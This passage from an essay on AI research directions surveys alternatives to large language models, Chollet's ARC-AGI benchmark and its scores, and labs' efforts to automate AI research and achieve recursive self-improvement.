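Silver and Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 essay that the most useful human data in mathematics, coding and science was running out. They wanted AI agents to learn over months or years from their own actions, with rewards from the world. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a person's heart rate and sleep instead of a judge's opinion of its advice. They pointed to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

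Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round. His best results come from games and mathematics, where a system can easily practice many times and its attempts can be scored exactly. A health assistant cannot learn to give diet advice by testing huge numbers of bad diets on people.

LeCun made a related objection in 2022 to an earlier paper by Silver and others, which claimed that reward is enough to produce intelligence. LeCun wrote that a reward is a single number, so it gives the learner very little information, and a system that relies on it needs a huge number of trials. He proposed that the system learn most of what it knows by predicting what it observes. The two approaches could be combined, since an agent with a good world model could practise in simulation before it acted. But Silver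 and LeCun would still disagree about which approach should get most of the computing power.

### A return to symbols

Some founders think neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI. William Tunstall-Pedoe sold an earlier company to Amazon, which used it in developing Alexa. He later founded UnlikelyAI to combine the two approaches, a method known as neurosymbolic AI. He thinks LLMs are unreliable because they can state something false as fluently as something true. A symbolic component can check the answer, as in Francesca Rossi's proposal, and can also show the steps. UnlikelyAI raised about $20 million in 2023, roughly a fiftieth of what AMI Labs raised. François Chollet's company, Ndea, is also combining neural networks with programs that search for explicit rules.

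LeCun doubts that a machine needs built-in symbols to reason. In his design, a system reasons by searching for the actions with the best predicted result, and he hopes it can do this by making many small adjustments to a plan. He conceded that this does not work for some choices. A driver at a fork, for example, has to go left or right, and a plan partway between the two leads off the road. For such choices, he allowed that a system might need heuristic search, the method Newell and Simon had put at the centre of symbolic AI.

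### Whether the labs need outsiders

The simplest reply to all these researchers is that scaling still works. Transformer, a news site about AI, finds little hard evidence that it will stop working soon, and suggests that LLMs might reach AGI before any of the alternatives are ready. Even if critics are right that people learn more efficiently than LLMs, a company with enough chips and data may not need an efficient learner to build AGI first.

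The labs have also taken up some of their critics' ideas. Reasoning models use reinforcement learning, and Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build "massive generative models that simulate the world". But DeepMind's world models are generative, which LeCun considers wasteful, and reasoning models still begin with human text, which Silver wants to rely on much less. If AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence found a clear advantage, a larger lab could probably copy it and train a bigger version.

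### Scott Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that even if LLMs cannot become AGI, the idea that replaces them may not be far away. To estimate how long a new paradigm (a new set of basic methods) might take, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

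Alexander counts LLMs from the publication of the transformer in 2017, so in 2026 they have lasted nine years. He gives even odds that an equally important advance will arrive within nine more years, and a 25% chance that it will arrive within three. He does not show the calculation, but the usual form of the rule gives the same numbers. If something has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is:

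s / (t + s)

With t = 9 and s = 3, the formula gives 3/12, or 25%. It assumes the present is a random moment in the period when LLMs dominate, so there is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of that period. If so, the nine years that have passed make up at least three quarters of it, and at most three years remain. The formula also gives a 75% chance of a successor within 27 years.

Some people think AGI needs a change as large as deep learning. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, 16 years ago, so the 25% point is a little over five years away.

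The rule also uses only how long LLMs have lasted and leaves out other useful evidence. The remaining ideas may be harder to find, which would lengthen the wait, while the growing number of researchers would shorten it. Alexander thinks these effects have roughly cancelled out in the past, and that AI's help will now speed up research. His estimate is for the next major advance, which may not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needs two such advances, the wait will probably be longer.

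Alexander's own list of landmarks shows how little the rule constrains a forecast. On that list, the next landmark after multi-layer networks in 1967 is modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have given a 25% chance of a successor by 1979, but it came 34 years after the forecast. This doesn't refute the rule, which also implied a 21% chance of waiting at least that long, but a rule that fits such different outcomes is little help in predicting the next few years. Alexander's estimate is more useful as a reply to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new idea.

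He also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly once somebody finds it. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he says most of that time went into scaling up, and the labs now have the computers. If LLMs stopped improving, he thinks the labs would spend a few months trying the alternatives they had "lying around".

JEPA gives some reason to doubt that it would take only months. LeCun proposed the full design in 2022, and four years later his company is still doing research. More computers might have sped up the work, but they would not have supplied the missing method for breaking a task into smaller goals. Alexander also says that labs will not risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, so somebody else has to develop the alternatives in the meantime. Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, has complained that too few people are doing so. Semafor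 suggests that the AI boom might even slow breakthroughs, because in the previous decade companies gave leading academics large resources and let them publish their discoveries immediately.

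## ARC-AGI, a test built on a belief about intelligence

François Chollet also thinks too few people work on alternatives to LLMs, and he has tried to change this with a set of puzzles and a prize fund of over a million dollars. He published the puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI), in 2019, when he worked at Google. LLM-based systems have since solved nearly all of them and done about as well on two later versions meant to be harder.

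### Learning quickly and knowing a lot

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He thought skill alone was poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. By his definition, DeepMind's Atari program was less intelligent than the human tester even in games where it scored higher, because it needed far more practice.

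Chollet's full formula is long, but its core is roughly this:

intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of value × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Value is how much we care about the task. Difficulty is how far a good solution has to differ from the simplest program that would have succeeded in training:

difficulty = H(solution, given the training program) / H(solution)

H(solution) is the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that turns the training program into that solution. If the solution takes 1,000 bits and the conversion takes 200, the difficulty is 0.2. If the training program already works, the difficulty is zero, and the system gets no credit for intelligence however well it performs. Prior knowledge counts against a system only as far as it helps with the task, so having read the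 whole internet lowers an LLM's score little unless some of what it read is useful for the test.

As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate the result exactly. But Chollet rejected their attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale. He compared the mind to the body. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive on Venus. He therefore wanted to compare machines with people on tasks that people can learn.

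Chollet mainly wanted a definition that would point researchers in a better direction, and he did not claim it was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. That seems right, but it only slightly weakens his proposal, given his aim.

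### A red object and a blue object

In one ARC puzzle, each example consists of two grids of coloured squares. The first shows a red object some distance from a blue one. In the second, the red object has moved until it touches the blue one. The test-taker sees a few such pairs, typically about three, then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second exactly, including its height and width.

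Memorised answers should not help, because each puzzle has its own rule and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private. People made most of the puzzles by hand, so nobody could solve the set by working out the program that generated it. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things and rely on what Chollet considered innate human knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

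Chollet listed several weaknesses in the test. The score was the share of puzzles solved, so it did not measure how difficult each puzzle was by his definition. No one had shown that a high score predicted success at anything else.

### Searching for a program

Chollet wrote in 2019 that existing machine learning, including deep learning, could not meaningfully approach ARC. He recommended program synthesis, in which software writes a program to fit a set of examples. For the red and blue puzzle, the program might find the red object, work out which direction the blue one is in, and move the red object one square at a time until they touch. A solver tries many combinations of such operations and keeps those that turn every example's first grid into its second. It then runs the best candidates on the test grid. This method can work with only two or three examples.

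The main problem is combinatorial explosion. With 100 possible operations, there are 10 billion five-step programs. Chollet proposes having a neural network suggest the most likely next steps. If it narrows the choice to three operations at each step, only 243 programs remain. He wants neural networks to guide the search instead of producing the answer themselves.

### The prize and the "off-ramp"

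Chollet wrote that he would judge his success by whether he diverted some researchers from trying to beat people at tests of skill. By June 2024 few had heard of his puzzles. He told Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, that LLMs store a huge number of small programs and fetch a suitable one when needed, but cannot put together a new one. For example, he said they could decode a message whose letters had been shifted three or five places along the alphabet, because such ciphers are common online, but failed when the shift was nine.

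Patel replied that Gemini 1.5, a Google LLM, had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a template in its training data. This answer was weak because it could explain away almost any success. ARC gave him a better one by letting other people check his view on problems that were supposed to have no template.

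In the same interview, Chollet called LLMs an "off-ramp on the path to AGI" and said OpenAI had set progress back by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed the company for ending the open publication of frontier research and for the hype that drew almost everyone into LLMs. Mike Knoop of the software company Zapier, who co-founded the prize with him, gave some support for the complaint about publication. He pointed out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 had given no technical detail, whereas the transformer had come out of a period of open sharing. But the number of years is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. To support it, Chollet, who was launching a prize for the neglected methods that day, would have to show that they would have got further. He said only that progress had been faster around 2015, when far fewer people worked on AI.

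The ARC Prize offered $500,000 to the first team to score 85% on ARC-AGI, which Knoop described as the lower bound of the human average. Winners had to publish their methods, a requirement that addressed one of Chollet's complaints. Knoop expected the puzzles to remain unsolved for years.

### Three versions in two years

Six months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, scored 75.7% within a cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet had told Patel he was sceptical that an LLM would reach 80% within a year. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed, but the test puzzles were not public.

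ARC Prize launched a second set of grid puzzles in March 2025 and a third, game-like version a year later. Scores rose faster on each new version than on the one before.

| Version | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | Cost limit of $10,000 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 87.5% | About 172 times the computation |
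| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | Released model, not the preview |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | Released model |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Best score at launch |
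| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's own context management |

Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, recalls that every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Scores changed little that spring, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

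Other models soon scored high on the third version too. ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to 20 November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table puts all third-version scores in one column without separating the two harnesses, so comparing these scores with Astra's 62.7% would be risky.

### How much the harness contributes

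TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score with the standard harness, which let it keep only its own notes between moves. The most widely quoted comparison, which TNW had also repeated, was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses.

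TNW's headline probably goes too far. Similar features had tripled Sol's scores in OpenAI's July report, but tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%. OpenAI may have used different games, but the gap is so large that much of Astra's advantage must come from the model.

A result from another company, Strands Agents, is harder to fit into this account. The company, which makes an open-source harness, says it reached 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This claim is about its own product and needs outside confirmation. If it is confirmed, some models with low official scores could already work out the games and mostly lacked a good way to keep track of them.

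People keep their memories between moves, so a harness that preserves the model's reasoning seems closer to how people take the test. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies.

The third version also came closer to Chollet's definition because it counts actions, which measures experience within the game. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. It now says that frontier models, once they understand a game, generally play about as efficiently as people. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, which was the median number of actions among players who completed the level.

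The comparison changes when efficiency is measured in dollars. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the same money would have bought roughly 1,470 human attempts. Chollet's 2019 paper also treated computation and energy as possible measures of efficiency, and Astra is probably still far behind people on both.

### Whether Chollet was wrong about LLMs

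Chollet's forecast failed, and he also seems to have misjudged how hard it would be to add deliberate reasoning to LLMs. Patel had told him that friends who believed in scaling expected to do this within a couple of years, using reinforcement learning. Chollet called that "the very hard and unobvious part", but three months later OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

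Chollet's defenders can say that reasoning models are no longer the LLMs he criticised. He had objected to models that answer without adapting to the problem, and making them larger had hardly improved their ARC scores, which rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In ARC Prize's announcement of the o3 result, Chollet conceded that it was a genuine breakthrough and that o3 could adapt to new tasks as earlier GPT models could not. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, much as program synthesis searches through programs. He also noted that it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he did not consider it AGI.

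This defence is about half right. Letting models reason at length solved ARC after pretraining larger ones had failed to. But o3 was still a transformer that began with pretraining, and the people Patel quoted had expected just this addition. Chollet had wanted a program search guided by neural networks instead.

Astra's play weakens Chollet's position. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down each game's rules and its own plans in a shorthand it made up. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs for combat and for predicting where patrols would go. This is program synthesis on a new problem, which Chollet had said LLMs could not do. He was wrong about that, though largely right that a system needs to build new programs.

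### Whether the puzzles measured what he meant

High scores could also mean that developers found ways to prepare for the test. Chollet had warned Patel that someone who generated hundreds of millions of similar puzzles could score very highly without much intelligence. Before the prize began, Jack Cole had reached 35% with a small language model that he trained on millions of generated puzzles and then retrained briefly on each test puzzle. Chollet said such a model would get only 1 or 2% without the brief retraining. He considered that retraining real adaptation, so the result partly supported his view.

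*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* notes Knoop's warning that LLMs may have seen ARC's public puzzles on GitHub during training. The labs later had a stronger reason to prepare for the test, because they were publicly reporting their scores on it. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all did so for new models in 2025, according to an ARC Prize analysis from that December, reposted on Longterm Wiki.

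Private puzzles make cheating harder, but they share a format with the public ones, and skill with the grids seems narrower than Chollet hoped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the second version and only 7.8% on the third with the standard harness. ARC Prize's November table shows the same pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first version, 78.1% on the second and 5.81% on the third, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55%. If solving the grids showed a general ability to pick up new skills, these models would probably do better at the simple games in the third version. The harness may account for part of the difference.

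In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it with Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities. Astra has a near-perfect ARC score and is much more general than a chess program, but it completes less than half of the workflows on AutomationBench, so such a score implies much less than he suggested. No test score can refute his definition of intelligence, but it is now harder to argue that the first two versions of ARC measured it well.

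### What the prize drew out

The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams and 90 papers, up from 47 papers the year before, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Its winner, NVARC, got less than half of Poetiq's score, but the comparison is unfair because Poetiq, which has an LLM revise its answers repeatedly, spent 150 times as much per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the contest's computing budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. This limit rewards cheap methods, which is closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency, while commercial labs can pay for higher scores.

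Some entrants did try program synthesis. Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which searches for programs without any neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). It solved 13.33% of the second version's public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's neural system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with 24.03% for NVARC alone the year before. The gain supports Chollet's belief that program synthesis and neural networks work better together, though 31.53% is still a third of the best LLMs' score. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

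Other entrants stayed with LLMs. ARC Prize reports that one winner of its first milestone prize for the third version started from a template built around GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The entry's best run used none of the extra components its author had added.

Ndea, the company Chollet founded with Knoop after leaving Google, is developing program synthesis guided by deep learning. None of the models ARC Prize added to its table in October and November 2026 came from Ndea. It may need more time, and it has far less money than the labs whose models were added. Chollet got those labs' attention, but they used his puzzles to improve LLMs, which is close to the opposite of what he wanted. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and come up with new ideas.

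## The belief that automated research will supply what is missing

Many people in frontier labs think they can reach AGI without first knowing what it requires, because an AI system good enough at research could find out. The goal is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself with little or no human help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that several AI companies are working towards it and that some see it as the future of AI development. If the people in these labs are right, objections like Sutton's and LeCun's matter much less, because an LLM that cannot learn from experience might still design a system that can.

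The idea dates back to at least the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, which included machines that improve themselves. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Douglas Lenat similarly hoped that Cyc would learn to teach itself by reading, but it never did. Today's labs have better evidence for this hope than Lenat had, because AI already does much of their engineering.

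### From writing code to choosing a direction

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, sets out the argument in most detail, starting with code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not always better.

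The next part of the argument is about experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. If those models scored 60% and 80%, closing half the gap would mean reaching 70%. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and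 the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The evidence is thinnest for the last step, choosing what to research. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had chosen better. The best model's choice was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a fair comparison of people and models, because it picked moments when the person had done badly. The choices were also small, such as what to try next when a training run keeps crashing, and doing better at them is far from working out that LLMs need a different design.

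Anthropic gives three replies to this objection. The first is that AI is "rarely advanced by 'eureka!' moments" and mostly improves when people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The second is that even if Claude never learns to choose directions well, people who spend their time choosing them can steer far more work than before. The third is that judgment may turn out to be like explaining jokes, which models did badly for a while and then learned to do.

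The second reply is convincing about speed, within limits. If AI did 95% of a project instantly and people did the other 5% at their old pace, the whole project would be only 20 times faster. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The replies are less convincing about what AGI needs. Anthropic counts the transformer as an exception to its rule about "eureka!" moments, and faster incremental work may not help much if AGI needs another idea that important. Anthropic concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce the necessary judgment. In one of its scenarios, which it considers unlikely, progress stalls, perhaps until somebody replaces the transformer.

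### What the labs say they have reached

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information described an automated researcher as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no threshold, such as a minimum success rate or a limit on human help. In OpenAI's own data for the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

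OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent might spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or the reverse.

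OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an "automated AI researcher" that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Pachocki has described it as "a whole research lab in a data center". Neither description includes a test, so OpenAI will have a lot of freedom to decide whether it has succeeded.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would also identify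 the problem and decide what work it required.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings, so Claude was judging how much of the work Claude had done. A steady bias in Claude's favour would not by itself explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but the records could also have changed, for example if staff began to write down more of what they asked agents to do. The records may also miss thinking that people do alone. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, Claude's share of the progress could be different, since one good decision about what to build can matter more than months of engineering.

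OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal share. This is only weak evidence that people choose the direction of the research, because a plan is usually much shorter than the code that carries it out.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see such developments as a sign that full automation of AI research is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The figures from 2026 make the mundane reading harder to defend, but they do not show that full automation will follow.

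### Where the money and computers go

The belief explicitly shapes research at OpenAI. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that the company has made this system its "North Star" for the next few years. The project combines its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network). OpenAI also cites safety as a reason, since an automated researcher could work on alignment.

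AI companies have backed this belief with computing power. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have started out tiny, but by mid-August the median researcher there was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on its most-used internal platform.

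It is harder to show that the belief determines what labs train their models to do. A lab that wants an automated researcher should prioritize coding and research tasks, and the models' rapid progress on these tasks suggests that labs have done so. But code also sells well and is easy to check, so a lab with no interest in self-improvement might train its models in much the same way.

The claim that this belief discourages work on alternatives to LLMs is also an inference. Someone who expects an automated researcher in March 2028 has little reason to pay people to spend ten years searching for a new design, since the machine might find one faster. This would strengthen the reluctance to explore new paradigms that Scott Alexander already sees in labs whose LLMs keep improving. OpenAI's post describes what has moved towards agents but does not identify which projects lost staff or computers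 as a result.

In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, which freed some computers. According to the post, reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the difference. The figures cover only reinforcement learning, but they suggest that holding back one model does not automatically free computers for a different kind of research.

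### How strong the feedback is

Even a lab that automates all its research might not see progress accelerate, because good ideas could become harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep accelerating even if labs stopped adding people and computers.

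Their basic model is a loop. Research makes training more efficient, so a lab gets a better model from the same computation, and the better model then helps with research. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

strength = (efficiency gained from more research) × (research gained from a better model) × (model improvement gained from efficiency)

Whether AI improvements compound depends on two numbers. The first is the percentage gain in training efficiency from 1% more research effort, and the second is the percentage gain in research productivity from a 1% gain in training efficiency. If their product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues set the first number at about 1, because research effort and training efficiency had both been growing roughly threefold a year. They measure models in points on Epoch's capabilities index, where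 a 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points. For the product to reach 1, a better model must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% per point, since 0.065 × 15% is about 1%.

The actual figure seems to be lower, at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is roughly what 16 successive gains of 9% would produce. Gains of 15% would have made them more than nine times as productive. At 9%, an improvement of 1% leads to another of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and the effect fades.

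The fourfold estimate is probably too high, as Anthropic itself says. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people are bad at judging such effects. A lower estimate would make the loop weaker still. But METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

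The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year. If that figure were used and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. Counting the recent surge in computing for coding agents as research effort would raise the threshold again. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but a poor basis for predicting when it might. Cunningham and colleagues call it very rough, think the feedback is getting stronger, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

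They also explain why a real acceleration could be brief. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that stage became free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would then slow again unless AI started improving the other stage.

### Two research questions and six days

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the missing step. It took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra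 money for chips. Each question's original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

On their own, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

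The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the authors, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

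Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the problems recurred. This time the agent used up its whole budget in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best candidate.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach. The study's core team also includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released most of their material for others to judge. Newer models may do better, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest models, partly because Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of one of them, Claude Fable 5, to do frontier AI research.

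The result is consistent with Anthropic's more successful experiment, in which people gave the agents a score to raise. In this study, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they did that badly. Anyone who hopes AI will discover what AGI requires is relying on agents to make that kind of decision well, because nobody has a score for how close an unfamiliar design is to AGI.

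### Searching near what already works

Another objection is that systems trained with current methods may look only for improvements to those methods. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, noticed something similar on a small scale. He said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. They distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve training, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Progress on the narrow abilities could accelerate without similar progress on the broad ones, so a lab might have models that keep getting better at making LLMs cheaper but still cannot learn a new job as a person does.

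Unfamiliar designs are also expensive to test. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in training methods have helped large models more than small ones. A promising design might therefore look poor until someone trains it on many chips, and using agents to produce more ideas does not make those chips cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. Agents working for the same companies towards the same goals could easily continue to favor such methods.

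The objection leaves open the possibility that agents will find something new. People also tend to stay close to the methods they know, and most researchers ignored deep networks for years. Cunningham and colleagues point out that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, even a narrow system might come across a broader advance, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep updating their weights after release. Such a method would answer Sutton's main complaint about LLMs.

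Agents could also help people who have an unusual idea but lack the staff to test it. LeCun's company, for example, could use them to run many more experiments on JEPA. Agents would help less with the module for setting smaller goals, which LeCun has yet to work out. The study by Kirgis and colleagues would be worth repeating with a question of that kind, taken from researchers who have found an answer but not yet published it.

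## Whether belief, money or results narrowed the research

Like AI agents, human researchers may be searching too close to methods that already work. AI research has become more concentrated. Critics often say it has narrowed around LLMs, and some blame the pursuit of AGI. However, belief in scaling is only one possible cause, and some of the evidence for narrowing is weaker than it first looks.

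### Measuring the range of research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied the AI papers in an online archive that held 1.84 million scientific articles by August 2020. Software grouped the words in the papers' abstracts into several hundred topics. The team then measured how evenly the papers covered these topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two called the Rao-Stirling index.

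For each pair of topics, the index multiplies their two shares of the papers together and then by the distance between the topics. It then adds up the results. Suppose a field has only two topics, 0.8 apart. If each accounts for half the papers, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If one accounts for 90%, the index falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.07.

By this index, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 and then stopped diversifying in 2017. The team found a slight decline after that in some of its checks, but "stagnation" describes most of the results better than "narrowing". The data end only two months after OpenAI released GPT-3.

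Klinger and colleagues then compared papers that involved companies with the rest, drawing samples of 1,000 from each group so that size would not distort the result. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. The difference was less clear when the team compared 188 individual organisations, allowing for how much each had published. Only 5 of the 18 versions of that analysis showed companies to be narrower by the usual statistical standard. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

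Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared random pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Their measure is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. The average hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell in almost a straight line from 2015, slowing slightly after 2021, so ChatGPT, released in late 2022, cannot have started the decline. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to researchers concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

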